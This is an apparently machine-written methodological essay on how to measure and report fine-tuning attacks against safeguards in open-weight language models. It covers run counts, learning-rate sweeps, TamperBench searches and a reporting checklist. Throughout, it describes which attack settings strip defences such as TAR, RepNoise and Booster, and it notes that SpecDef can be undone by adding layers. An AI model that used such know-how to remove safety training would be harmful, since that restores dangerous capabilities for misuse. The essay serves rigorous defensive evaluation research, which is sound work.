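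Fraser and colleagues measured the second source by giving the same model the same requests five times. The scores varied more for fine-tuned models than for the original ones. One model rebuked the user for a racist request in one answer and complied in another. An experimenter can remove this variation by setting the temperature to zero, as in the original RepNoise tests, but users of a downloaded model can set any temperature.

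### The arithmetic of three runs

For $n$ runs with mean $\bar{x}$ and standard deviation $s$, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true mean is

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $t_{n-1}$ comes from Student's t-distribution, which allows for the fact that $s$ is itself an estimate. For three runs, $t_2$ is 4.30 and the interval extends 2.48 standard deviations either side of the mean.

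Rosati and colleagues report 90 ± 60 steps to the target for GradDiff at a learning rate of 8 × 10⁻⁶. The interval runs from −59 to 239 steps. An attack can't take a negative number of steps, so the normal distribution assumed by the formula evidently doesn't fit.

The individual run results would be more informative, but nobody can recover them with certainty from this entry. Three sets of multiples of ten fit it: 30, 90 and 150; 20, 120 and 130; and 50, 60 and 160. The fastest attack may have taken as few as 20 steps or as many as 50.

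Calculating the interval from the logarithms of the step counts keeps it from including negative values. If the runs took 30, 90 and 150 steps, their geometric mean is 74 steps and the interval extends from 10 to 571. That still covers almost everything from immediate failure to the 510-step cap.

The standard deviation is even less certain than the mean. With three runs from a normal distribution, the 95% confidence interval for the true standard deviation extends from about half the published figure to more than six times it. For GradDiff, that is 31 to 377 steps. A small published standard deviation may just mean that three runs happened to agree.

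Comparing two models is also hard with so few seeds. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, the runs on TAR took 40, 70 and 90 steps, and those on ELM all took 20. Every TAR run was slower than every ELM run, which is the clearest ranking three runs per model can give. If the two models were equally resistant, the three slowest runs would all be TAR's one time in 20. They would all be ELM's equally often, so a two-sided rank test can't give a p-value below 0.10.

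Three runs can still be informative when the effect is large. Nguyen and colleagues tested a reduced version of BECON with three seeds on a model trained on arithmetic problems mixed with harmful examples. Harmfulness was 3.62% with a standard deviation of 1.47, compared with 14.54% for ordinary training. The upper end of the interval for the mean is about 7.3%, far below the score for ordinary training, though they give no standard deviation for that score.

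### Three failures in a row

For a defence that seems to hold, the more useful quantity is often the chance $p$ that a single attack succeeds. If $n$ independent attacks all fail, the highest value of $p$ that remains plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

For three runs, $p$ is 0.63, so when all three runs in a cell diverge, the result is compatible with an attack that works up to 63% of the time. An experimenter needs 59 runs without a success to bring the limit below 5%.

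| Runs | Half-width of the 95% interval for the mean, in standard deviations | Highest plausible success rate if every run fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.48 | 63% |
| 5 | 1.24 | 45% |
| 10 | 0.72 | 26% |
| 20 | 0.47 | 14% |
| 59 | 0.26 | 5% |

SpecDef at α = 10,000 collapsed in three runs at each of five learning rates. Counting these as 15 failed attacks would lower the upper limit on the attack's chance of success to 18%, but only if that chance is the same at every learning rate. An attacker who finds a rate at which the attack sometimes works will use it.

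The limit of 63% is the worst case that fits the data, not an estimate. If an experimenter knows why the runs collapsed, as with SpecDef's enlarged gradients, a success rate near 63% may be very unlikely. That knowledge justifies more trust in the defence than three runs alone would, but the paper then has to spell out the argument from the mechanism.

### Attackers who try again

An attacker who makes $m$ independent attempts succeeds at least once with probability

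$$1 - (1-p)^m$$

If an attack has a 20% chance of success per attempt, at least one of ten attempts will succeed 89% of the time, but an experimenter who runs it only three times has a 51% chance of seeing no success.

| Success chance per run | Chance that three test runs all fail | Chance of a success in ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 40% |
| 20% | 51% | 89% |
| 50% | 13% | 99.9% |

A mean can hide a successful attack. Suppose five attacks end at 25%, 25%, 25%, 25% and 62% on WMDP-Bio. The mean of 32% makes the defence look only slightly weakened, even though one of the five attacks brought back the knowledge and the attacker can keep that model and delete the rest.

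BECON and RepNoise are a real example of this. At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, their mean scores are nearly equal, 33.4 and 32.7, but their most harmful runs reached 34.3 and 46.2. An attacker with three attempts would therefore do much better against RepNoise. This assumes that the attacker can rerun whatever the seed changed. If the seed changed the training of the defence, the attacker can't rerun it, and would reach 46.2 only if the developer had happened to release that version of the model.

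Mean harmfulness is the right summary for an ordinary user, who fine-tunes once and keeps the result. Qi and colleagues distinguish this average-case safety, such as whether that user will remove a safeguard by accident, from worst-case security against a determined attacker. The mean number of steps is also a fair measure of how much training an attack needs when every run reaches the target. It becomes misleading when some runs fail, especially if those runs are averaged in at the step cap or at the step where they collapsed.

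### Better summaries of a few runs

With three or five runs, it is simplest to publish every result. A plot with one point per run takes no more room than a bar with an error line, and readers can use it to tell three moderate results from two failures and a success. Qi and colleagues plot the mean RepNoise score with the lowest and highest of the five runs, so readers can judge both the typical attack and the best one.

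The best run is the natural summary for security, but its score depends on the number of runs. If scores are normally distributed, the highest of three is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, the highest of five 1.16 and the highest of ten 1.54. With a standard deviation of 15 points, close to RepNoise's, going from three runs to ten raises the expected best score by about ten points. Comparisons of best runs therefore need the same number of runs for each model. A similar problem arises when reporting the best of many *settings*.

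A success rate needs an interval too, because few readers would guess from a count like "2 of 3" how wide that interval is. Two successes in three runs, as for GradDiff at 5 × 10⁻⁶, give an exact 95% interval from 9% to 99%.

Researchers often use the bootstrap to avoid assuming a normal distribution. It draws many new samples of the same size from the observed runs, with replacement, and uses the spread of their means to measure uncertainty. With three runs, there are only 27 possible draws. One contains only the lowest run, and its probability of 1/27, or 3.7%, is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval leaves out at the bottom. The same holds at the top, so the standard 95% bootstrap interval for three different values runs from the lowest to the highest.

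That interval is too narrow. Three runs all fall on the same side of the true median one time in four, so their range contains the median only 75% of the time. This rises to 94% with five runs and above 95% with six. The bootstrap is even less reliable if all three attacks fail, because every draw then contains three failures. It estimates a success rate of zero with an interval of zero width, even though the data are consistent with a rate as high as 63%.

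Reinforcement learning researchers also work with a handful of runs per task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal et al., 2021) recommends pooling runs over many tasks. Its bootstrap resamples the runs within each task and then computes one score across all tasks, so a benchmark with dozens of tasks can give a usable confidence interval from a few runs per task. A paper that attacks one defence on many models could pool its runs the same way, but the interval would describe the defence's average over those models and couldn't show that any one of them is secure.

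### The cost of more seeds

Repeating every attack is expensive. A table of ten defences at five learning rates takes 150 runs with three seeds and 2,950 with 59. Fraser and colleagues could fine-tune GPT-4o-mini only through OpenAI's paid service. One training run cost $37.95 on Dolly and $17.42 on Alpaca, and they varied the seed only on Alpaca.

On a fixed budget, running more seeds also means testing fewer models. Zloczower and colleagues ran each of their 72 combinations once. This is reasonable for their general conclusion that defences erode, but a poor basis for claims about a single combination. For papers claiming that one model is safer than another, Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to weigh testing five models once each against testing one model five times.

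The number of seeds can vary between cells. A single verified success refutes the claim that a released model withstands an attack, so an experimenter can stop repeating an attack once a run succeeds. If the true success rate is 20%, this takes five runs on average. Only the cells where the defence appears to hold need many runs, and there are usually few of them.

The first extra runs are also the most valuable. At the same standard deviation, going from three runs to five halves the width of the interval for the mean, and going from five to ten narrows it by another two fifths. Many relearning attacks last under 100 steps, so two more runs cost little. But at the price assumed earlier, the 10,000-step attack of O'Brien and colleagues would cost roughly $100 a run, or about $5,900 for 59 runs. A company about to release a model can afford that more easily than a university group. A group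 that stops after five failed attacks can still publish the result alongside the 45% limit.

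## Learning rates and the search for the strongest attack

Changing the learning rate, unlike changing the seed, changes the attack itself and can decide whether a defence appears to work. Rosati and colleagues trained the TAR model on WMDP-Bio at five learning rates. At the lowest, 10⁻⁶, accuracy had risen only from 29.0% to 30.7% after 510 steps. It passed 60% after 126 steps at 5 × 10⁻⁶ and after 66 steps at 10⁻⁵.

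Other defences show the same pattern as TAR. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, seven of the nine older defences tested stayed below 60% for all 510 steps in every run, but at 8 × 10⁻⁶ all nine reached 60% in every run.

### The same sweep on the undefended model

The table compares TAR with an undefended Llama model in both of Rosati and colleagues' experiments. Each entry is the mean number of steps to reach a score of 60%.

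| Learning rate | Relearning, TAR | Relearning, undefended | Harmful fine-tuning, TAR | Harmful fine-tuning, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | Not reached in 510 | 93 | Not reached in 2,597 | 293 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 126 | 30 | 103 | 96 |
| 8 × 10⁻⁶ | 76 | 20 | 76 | 76 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 66 | 20 | 76 | 63 |
| 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 66 | 10 | 46 | 40 |

With TAR, harmful fine-tuning takes nearly nine times as long, or longer, at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but TAR has no measurable effect at 8 × 10⁻⁶. The two models may not have exactly the same base, so small differences between them mean little, but a difference in base could not explain a ninefold delay that disappears at the higher rate. TAR's resistance to harmful fine-tuning therefore depends on the attacker choosing a very low learning rate.

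The relearning columns show a different pattern. TAR falls at four of the five rates, but it takes three to seven times as many steps as the undefended model at each of them. Rosati and colleagues write that some methods delayed relearning, but "only under smaller learning rates". Their table doesn't support this for TAR, which took 66 steps at the highest rate, compared with 10 for the undefended model. Part of that gap comes from TAR's lower starting accuracy. Still, the sweep shows that TAR doesn't prevent relearning, but not that it fails to slow it.

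The undefended column also shows that a rate of 10⁻⁶ can work on an ordinary model, which reached the target in 93 steps. The TAR model may have needed more than 510 steps. If we add up the learning rates over each run, assuming they fall linearly to zero after the warm-up, TAR's defence failed at totals of about 4.7 × 10⁻⁴, 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ and 4.1 × 10⁻⁴ in the three middle rows. The whole run at 10⁻⁶ adds up to only 2.6 × 10⁻⁴. A run planned for 800 to 950 steps would have matched the other totals. That longer attack might still have failed, since accuracy had barely moved by step 510, but we can't tell from the published result whether the defence holds at low rates or the attack stopped too early.

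The best learning rate also differs between models. The attack on NPO-SAM, another unlearning method in the table, succeeded fastest at 10⁻⁵, after 43 steps, and took 63 steps at 3 × 10⁻⁵. The attack on the undefended model succeeded fastest at 3 × 10⁻⁵. An experimenter who tuned the attack on the undefended model and reused that learning rate on NPO-SAM would overstate the steps needed by nearly half.

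The learning rate an attack needs also differs between optimisers. With AdamW at 10⁻⁵, the ELM model passed 60% after 26 steps. With Muon at the same rate, it was at 29% after 765 steps, and the attack succeeded only at a rate five times higher, after 316 steps. LoRA attacks on gpt-oss-20b used rates from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³, all above the range for full training, and the attack at the lowest rate took three times as long as the one at the highest. A range that suits one kind of attack can make another look harmless, so each kind needs its own sweep, on both models.

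### The attacker's best setting

If attackers can choose the learning rate, the fair comparison is between the fastest attack on the defended model and the fastest on the undefended one:

$$R_{\text{best}} = \frac{\min_{\eta} T_{\text{defended}}(\eta)}{\min_{\eta} T_{\text{undefended}}(\eta)}$$

where $T(\eta)$ is the number of steps to the target at learning rate $\eta$. For TAR this gives 6.7 in relearning and 1.2 in harmful fine-tuning.

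An average over the sweep would depend as much on the experimenter's choice of rates as on the defence. If capped runs count as 510 steps, the relearning attack on TAR takes an average of 169 steps over the five rates. Adding a sixth rate, too low for any model to learn anything, would raise the average to 226 without making the defence any stronger. The minimum would stay at 66. Adding rates can lower the minimum but can't raise it, so a defender gains nothing by padding the sweep with weak attacks.

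A real attacker doesn't know the best learning rate in advance and has to search for it. On TAR, the five relearning attacks together take about 850 steps per seed, compared with 66 for the best run. But the search needs doing only once, because anyone who finds a good setting can publish it or the attacked model, and papers that test defences publish their sweeps. The search takes training steps, just as the attack does, so a paper can report the steps in the best run alongside the total for all the runs it took to find it.

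### TamperBench's forty trials

Trying five learning rates still varies only one hyperparameter. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to search over several at once. They tested 21 open-weight Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each with a published defence such as TAR, RR or LAT.

Each model underwent nine attacks:

- six kinds of malicious training, which include full and LoRA training on harmful answers, the same material in French, and three forms of "jailbreak-tuning" that pair harmful answers with a fixed framing
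- two kinds of training on harmless text, one full and one with LoRA
- one attack that changes the model's internal representation of the prompt and leaves the weights alone

Each model underwent 40 trials of each of the eight training attacks, which produced 6,720 attacked models in total. A trial is one complete attack with its own learning rate, from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³, and number of steps, from 16 to 1,024. The trials also varied in learning-rate schedule, prompt format and, for LoRA, the size of the added matrices. Optuna, a program for Bayesian optimisation, chose each new setting based on earlier results. The ninth attack ran only once per model, at a fixed setting, because each run took seven to eight times as much compute as a training attack.

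From each set of 40 trials, they kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score among those within the 10% utility bound. A model's worst-case score is the highest of its nine results. This score exceeded 0.74 for all 21 models and was between 0.86 and 0.90 for the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights.

No single attack would have found all of these maxima. The most effective form of jailbreak-tuning gave the highest score on 14 of the 21 models. But the six malicious attacks had fairly similar average scores across models, from 0.76 to 0.84. With 40 trials per attack, the choice of attack mattered less than one might expect from papers that test one attack at one setting.

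The search probably understates what a determined attacker could do. Hossain and colleagues used Optuna to maximise harmfulness alone and applied the utility bound only afterwards. Settings that break the model can score highly, so Optuna runs more trials with similar settings, which the bound then excludes. Including the bound from the start would leave more of the 40 trials for usable models. It is also unclear how long the attacks lasted. The listed settings allow up to 1,024 steps but specify a single pass through 1,350 examples, which takes 85 steps at the stated batch size of 16. In Hugging Face's trainer, a step limit normally overrides the number of passes, so the longest attacks probably went through the data about twelve times.

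A wider search doesn't always find stronger attacks. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 70 trials, Hossain and colleagues let the search choose among three optimisers instead of using AdamW alone. The best score stayed around 0.63, and the attack that reached it still used AdamW. Increasing the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000 raised the best score to about 0.7.

The scores for harmless training also come from the most harmful of 40 trials, but nobody who adapts a model for a harmless task searches for the most harmful setting. Undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 over the two harmless attacks. CRL, a defence that trains the model to represent harmful and harmless requests differently, lowered that to 0.26. Both figures reflect the risk to an unlucky user. A median over the 40 trials would better estimate the typical user's risk, which is lower.

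### Defences against full and weakened attacks

Of the five published defended models, only TAR did much better than the undefended one under malicious attack. Its worst-case score was 0.12 lower, but TAR had already reduced the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than half before any attack. The size of the benefit also depends on the scoring model. The 0.12 difference comes from using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. With a smaller scoring model that researchers can run themselves, TAR averaged 0.41 over the malicious attacks and the undefended model averaged 0.76, which would look like a substantial defence.

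Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to Llama-3-8B, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, using the settings recommended in the original papers. Four of them, Booster, CRL, SDD and RSN-Tune (which retrains the neurons most involved in refusing), had average scores across the malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended model's on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR lowered that average from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

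Several of these defences were designed for a weaker attacker, so their failure against a strong one might not be strong evidence against the original papers' claims. Hossain and colleagues tested this with a weakened LoRA attack, limited to 64 steps on training data that was only 2% harmful. At the usual batch size, this attack trains the model on about 20 harmful examples.

They did this for Booster and for TAR-V, a simplified version of TAR. They searched for the strongest weakened attack on the undefended model, tuned the defence against it, and then searched again for the strongest attack on the tuned defence. Without the last search, they would have measured only how well the defence resists the one attack it was tuned against.

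| Defence and model | Weakened attack, score before and after tuning the defence | Full attack, tuned defence |
|---|---|---|
| Booster, Qwen3-8B | 0.56 to 0.07 | 0.82 or higher |
| Booster, Llama-3-8B | 0.56 to 0.41 | 0.82 or higher |
| TAR-V, Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.39 to 0.22 | 0.82 or higher |

The contrast is widest for Booster on Qwen3-8B, where an experimenter could truthfully report either that the defence almost eliminates the harm from fine-tuning or that it does almost nothing. Tuning also reduced the damage to ordinary ability in five of the six combinations of defence and model. With Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, for example, the drop in MMLU-Pro score shrank from 14 points to 8.

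The weakened attack is a fair test for a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data and whose filters may miss a few harmful examples. An attacker who has a model's weights has no reason to dilute the harmful data or to stop at step 64, so the test is a poor one for open weights. A paper that reports a low score under the weakened attack should therefore say that the result supports claims only about fine-tuning by such a company.

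### How the best result grows with the number of trials

Forty trials will usually find a stronger attack than five, so the best score means little without the number of trials behind it. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, worked out how to report this for ordinary machine learning, where researchers try many settings and publish the best. Suppose an experimenter has run $B$ trials with randomly chosen settings and sorted the scores from lowest, $v_{(1)}$, to highest, $v_{(B)}$. The estimated best score from only $n$ trials is

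$$\hat{\mathbb{E}}[V_n^*] = \sum_{i=1}^{B} v_{(i)}\left[\left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^n\right]$$

The bracketed term is the probability that $v_{(i)}$ is the highest of $n$ random draws from the recorded scores. The probability that all $n$ draws are no higher than $v_{(i)}$ is $(i/B)^n$, and subtracting the probability that they are all lower gives the probability that $v_{(i)}$ is the maximum. For $n = 1$, the formula gives the ordinary mean. The calculation uses existing trials, so it requires no new training runs.

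In a hypothetical example, an attacker tries five random settings against each of two defences. Defence A's harmfulness scores are 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.52 and 0.55, and defence B's are 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.80.

| Trials available to the attacker | Expected best score, A | Expected best score, B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.70 |

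Model B is safer than model A against an attacker who gets one try, but less safe against an attacker who gets three. Reporting a single number therefore means choosing one of these attackers without saying so.

Real comparisons reverse in the same way. Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each for two methods of classifying film reviews. The simpler method had the higher expected best accuracy with up to about ten trials, and the other, a neural network, did better with more. In another of their experiments, one method was best for budgets under two hours, a second for budgets between six hours and a day, and a third for budgets of around ten days. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020), which re-examines their reporting method, also warns that small and large budgets can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

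With five recorded trials, the formula puts B's expected best of five at 0.70, although the best of them reached 0.80. It draws with replacement and can pick the same trial twice, so its estimate tends to be too low when $n$ is close to the number of recorded trials. Drawing without replacement avoids this and gives 0.56, 0.68 and 0.80 for two, three and five trials. Neither version can estimate the best result for more trials than the experimenter ran.

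A more serious problem for TamperBench is that the formula assumes independent random settings. Optuna's later trials depend on its earlier ones, so shuffling them misrepresents the search. Experimenters who use a program like Optuna can instead plot the best score so far against the trial number, and repeat the whole search a few times to see how much that curve varies. Plain random search is less efficient, but the formula can then give the curve without repeating the search.

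If 40 independent random settings all fail, up to 7% of the settings in the search range could still succeed (at 95% confidence, using the same calculation as for repeated seeds).

*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* compares small and full searches for attack settings against TAR and SEAM. Its attacks raised success rates to between 16% and 96%, from below 10% in nearly every case. A full search over 96 settings gave the highest rates. Twenty random settings recovered on average 60% of the full search's success according to the text, or about two thirds according to an average of the published table. Ten settings chosen for their success on a separate set of prompts recovered 85%. A small search was therefore enough to reveal most of the danger, but the exact figures need some caution because TAR's full-search result on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests,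 is 33% in one table and 77% in another.

The full search in that paper also takes an unusual maximum, counting a prompt as a success if any of the 96 settings worked on it. Different settings may work on different prompts, so SEAM's 73% on BeaverTails doesn't mean that any one attacked model complied with 73% of the requests. The best single setting, chosen on the separate prompts, reached 58%. Both numbers are legitimate, but the 73% applies only to an attacker who can keep several attacked models and try each in turn.

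### Lucky winners

Too small a search makes a defence look better than it is, but a large search over noisy scores can make it look worse. The trial with the highest score is often both effective and lucky, so its score overstates how effective it was.

Suppose that the true effectiveness of different settings has a standard deviation of $\sigma_s$, and that chance adds noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma_e$ to each measured score. If both are normally distributed, the winner of $k$ independent trials looks better than it really is by an average of

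$$c_k\,\frac{\sigma_e^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_e^2}}$$

where $c_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ standard normal draws, about 2.16 for 40 trials. With noise of 0.03 and settings that differ by 0.10, the winner's score is about 0.02 too high. If the settings differ by only 0.02, the error rises to 0.05, because luck then decides most of the ranking. Bayesian search makes this worse by concentrating its later trials on settings that are about equally good.

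Errors of this size are too small to explain the defences' failure in TamperBench. A worst-case score above 0.74 would remain high after subtracting 0.05, and the pattern holds over 21 models. The bias matters for small differences, such as the 0.04 or less that separates four of the defences from no defence. The defended and undefended models had the same number of trials, so much of the bias should cancel, unless one model's scores are noisier than the other's. Because RepNoise's results varied so much between seeds, a sweep would inflate its score more than that of a more stable defence.

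The utility filter has the same weakness, because some models pass it only through lucky guesses. The search selects for harmful models, and harmful training often damages ability, so the selected model is more likely than the average trial to have passed the filter by luck.

The strongest attack found in a search needs to be measured again, and the right retest depends on the claim. To find out how harmful one attacked model is, the experimenter keeps its weights and tests it on new prompts. Even if those weights came from a lucky training run, the harm is real, because an attacker would keep them too. To find out whether the training setting works reliably, the experimenter has to train again with new seeds and then test on new prompts. Hossain and colleagues describe no such retest of their strongest attacks, so their scores are best read as the highest found in the search.

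Results can change a lot on new prompts. In one test of SEAM in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, the setting that did best on the selection prompts succeeded on only 8% of the HarmBench test prompts, compared with 5% for a random setting. The top five settings together reached 90%, so they included good attacks, but the top-ranked setting was not one of them. Retesting the top few settings is therefore safer than retesting only the first, and the extra compute is manageable. Retesting five settings with three new seeds each adds 15 runs to a search of 40.

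Tuning a defence introduces this bias in reverse. When Hossain and colleagues tuned Booster and TAR-V, they ran 30 trials and kept the defence with the lowest harmfulness after the attack, which favours defences that did well by chance in that one test. They then searched for attacks afresh, so Booster's 0.07 on Qwen3-8B is not simply the luckiest of 30 scores. A paper that publishes the winning score from tuning without running a new attack leaves this bias in its result.

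## What a comparable report contains

Readers can compare two fine-tuning attack experiments only if both papers state the choices behind their numbers. No official list of those choices seems to exist, and Hossain and colleagues write in their TamperBench paper that there is "no standard approach to evaluate tamper resistance". The bodies most likely to set a reporting standard are MLCommons (which runs the MLPerf benchmarks), NIST (the US standards agency), the UK AI Security Institute and the Frontier Model Forum (an association of AI developers), but none of them appears to have published one for such tests.

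### Existing checklists

The closest precedent comes from research on adversarial examples. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by Carlini and colleagues, contains a checklist of common flaws in tests of defences. The flaws they consider severe include a vague description of the attacker, attacks that take no account of how the defence works, and failure to release the model and code. They include the last item because researchers in an earlier project spent five times as long re-implementing published defences as attacking them.

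Some of the checklist's items apply to fine-tuning with little change. For attacks that alter an image, the checklist calls for a plot of the success rate against the limit on the alteration, extended until the attack always succeeds. If the experimenter sets no limit, it calls for the size of the alteration instead of a success rate. Fine-tuning has no natural limit, so the equivalent result is the amount of training the attack needed to succeed.

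Other items need adapting for fine-tuning. Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring each image by the attack that works best on it, since an attacker can choose a different attack for every image. Applying the same rule to fine-tuning, as the 96-setting search on SEAM did, assumes an attacker who keeps several attacked models.

Three groups have made recommendations for fine-tuning attacks in particular:

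- Qi and colleagues advise researchers to limit their claims to narrow, well-defined attackers. Their work has already changed practice, since Rosati and colleagues credit it for their decision to shuffle the training data differently for each seed.
- Zloczower and colleagues recommend measuring a defence while the attack continues, testing capability at the same time, and attacking an undefended model in the same way.
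- Hossain and colleagues recommend a separate search for the best settings of each attack on each model, under an explicit utility bound. Their toolkit requires the user to declare every attack setting.

A second toolkit, *TamperTest*, also measures the model throughout an attack and summarises the results as a "tamper resistance integral". It runs on Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's general evaluation software.

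General rules for reporting experiments cover less of the problem. NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has a checklist on which authors state whether they report error bars and which sources of variation the bars capture. A paper could satisfy the checklist by reporting 176 ± 288, even though none of the three attacks behind that mean succeeded. STREAM, a 2025 standard for describing chemical and biological evaluations in developers' model reports, is closer in subject, but it is meant for tests of what a model can do, not for measuring how long an attack takes.

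### The items to report

The last column of this table names a source when an existing recommendation or practice covers the item. "Synthesis" marks a requirement that follows from the cases in earlier sections but does not appear in this form in any of these checklists.

| Item | What to state | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and attacker | What the defence should prevent; the attacker's knowledge, data and budget | Carlini and colleagues; Qi and colleagues |
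| Model and code | The exact model files, attack code and software versions | Carlini and colleagues |
| Target score | The target and the reason for it; the scores before the attack and before the defence | Synthesis |
| Measurement | Evaluation interval, number of test questions, scoring rule, any second check after a pass | Synthesis |
| Divergence rule and utility bound | The test and limit for each; the model that sets the baseline; which outcome counts if a run meets two rules | Hossain and colleagues for the utility bound; synthesis for the rest |
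| Step cap | The cap, the learning-rate schedule, the number of passes through the data, the score of each capped run | Zloczower and colleagues for testing longer attacks; synthesis for the rest |
| Outcome counts | How many runs reached the target, diverged or hit the cap | Synthesis |
| Every run's result | Last step, outcome and final score | Synthesis |
| Seeds by type | How many seeds for the defence and how many for the attack | The NeurIPS checklist for naming the source of variation; synthesis for the split |
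| Search | Range of each setting, number of trials, rule for picking the best, result of a retest, attacks tried and dropped | Carlini and colleagues for the settings; Dodge and colleagues for the number of trials; synthesis for the rest |
| Undefended reference | The same attack and the same search on a model without the defence | Zloczower and colleagues; Carlini and colleagues |
| Cost | Training tokens, batch size, which weights the attack trained, memory, time per step | Zloczower and colleagues for tokens; synthesis for the rest |

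The claim should refer to fine-tuning, not tampering in general. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* argues that resistance to harmful fine-tuning is only part of tamper resistance, because people who run a model themselves can manipulate its prompts or internal representations using far fewer resources. A defence can do well on every item in the table and still fail against these manipulations.

Reports need to describe the scoring rule in more detail than they usually do. In the harmful fine-tuning experiment of Rosati and colleagues, an answer counts as harmful if the classifier gives it a probability of at least 0.6 (or possibly above 0.6), and the attack succeeds if more than 60% of answers are harmful. A reader who sees only "0.6" can't tell which of these two thresholds is meant.

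For the utility bound, a paper should also state whether the developers used the same capability test to tune the defence. Zloczower and colleagues disclose that they did this for four of their six defences. The capability scores at release may therefore overstate how well those four preserve capability.

Authors often leave out attacks that failed. Rosati and colleagues mention trying to get around SpecDef by quantising the model (storing its weights at lower precision) and by simple rescaling, but they give no results because both attempts immediately made the model numerically unstable. Another researcher would need the settings to judge whether a more careful version might work.

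A token count alone can also understate the time and memory an attack needs. When Rosati and colleagues undid their own defence on a small model by adding layers, memory use rose from 1.63 to 9.30 gigabytes and the average step went from 2.7 to 7.5 seconds. An attack on the enlarged model could take nearly three times as long as an attack on the original with the same number of tokens.

### A completed example

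The next table applies the list to one entry from the relearning experiment of Rosati and colleagues, for TAR at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵:

66 ± 25 (0.618 ± 0.010)

| Item | Supplied by the paper | Missing or only inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Claim and attacker | The attacker has the weights and 1,020 WMDP-Bio training questions, but can't afford to train a model from scratch or distil one | No figure for the attacker's budget |
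| Model and code | A public TAR model from Hugging Face; PyTorch 2.9.1 | The exact model file; the preprint has "REDACTED" in place of the code link |
| Target score | Above 60%, from a start of 29.0% | The reason for 60%; this model's score before TAR |
| Measurement | 255 held-out questions | The interval, which the paper states only for harmful fine-tuning; ten steps fits |
| Divergence rule and utility bound | Doubled perplexity on 100 WikiText2 samples; no run diverged | Any capability score after the attack |
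| Step cap | 510 steps, or three epochs, with a 10% warm-up | Nothing that affects this entry |
| Outcome counts | Not printed | Three successes, inferred from the mean, the spread and the lack of a dagger |
| Every run's result | Only the mean and standard deviation | 40, 70 and 90 steps, by inference; the three final scores can't be worked out |
| Seeds by type | Three attack seeds, which shuffle the data | How much the result depends on TAR's own training seed |
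| Search | Five learning rates from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Results of the trial runs that set this range |
| Undefended reference | Llama-3.1-8B, 10 steps | Whether TAR's developers started from the same model |
| Cost | Six questions a step; all weights trained; A100 and L40S processors | Tokens, memory and time per step; the runs used 240, 420 and 540 questions, by inference |

Much of the missing information would fit in a sentence or two. Some of it may be available once the code is public, since Rosati and colleagues write that they provide configuration files for every setting they report. But those files would not necessarily contain the results of each run.

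The inferred individual results are less certain for some other entries. For SpecDef on a model without unlearning, one entry reads 12 ± 4. Three runs averaging between 12 and 13 steps would total between 36 and 39, but three multiples of ten can't add up to that. Five runs of 10, 10, 10, 10 and 20 steps would fit. Five runs could also explain two more entries in the same table, 14 ± 5 and 18 ± 10, which have the same problem. Either some entries contain more than the stated three runs, or the measurements weren't always ten steps apart. Both possibilities make it less reliable to infer individual results from the published means, including the one for TAR above. A list of the individual results would show which explanation is correct.

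### A weak claim and a well-supported one

The TAR entry and its undefended reference could lead to this claim:

> TAR makes relearning 6.7 times slower.

The arithmetic is correct, but the claim leaves out the attack, the target, the number of runs and the large uncertainty in the undefended result. It also suggests that the whole delay comes from resistance to training. A better-supported version is longer:

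Full fine-tuning on WMDP-Bio questions at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ raised a published TAR model's score from 29.0% to above 60% on 255 held-out questions. All three runs succeeded, apparently after 40, 70 and 90 steps of six questions each. Undefended Llama models, which started closer to the target, needed at most 10 steps in one experiment and 20 in another. TAR delayed this attack but did not stop it, and its lower starting score explains part of the delay. The attack also succeeded at three of the four lower learning rates tested.

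A reader can dispute specific points in this version, for example by objecting that an attacker would have articles instead of test questions. The word "apparently" is needed only because the individual results had to be inferred, so the original researchers could delete it.

If no attack succeeds, the report should also state how high a success rate the runs cannot rule out. For SpecDef at α = 10,000 and the same learning rate, it should say that all three runs collapsed by step 10, which is compatible with an attack that works up to 63% of the time. It should also say that an attacker who adds layers can undo the defence, rather than claim that "SpecDef prevents relearning".

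### Costs and a reduced version

Experimenters already know most of these items and can report them without extra training runs. The table ranks the items from least to most work.

| Extra cost | Items |
|---|---|
| Writing only | Claim and attacker; model and code; target score; rules for measuring and stopping; outcome counts; every run's result; number and type of seeds; range of the search; tokens and time |
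| More measurements in existing runs | A shorter interval early in the attack; a second check after a pass; a capability test of the attacked model |
| More attacks | The undefended reference; more attack seeds; more trials; a higher step cap |
| New defended models or new attack methods | More defence seeds; attacks designed around the defence |

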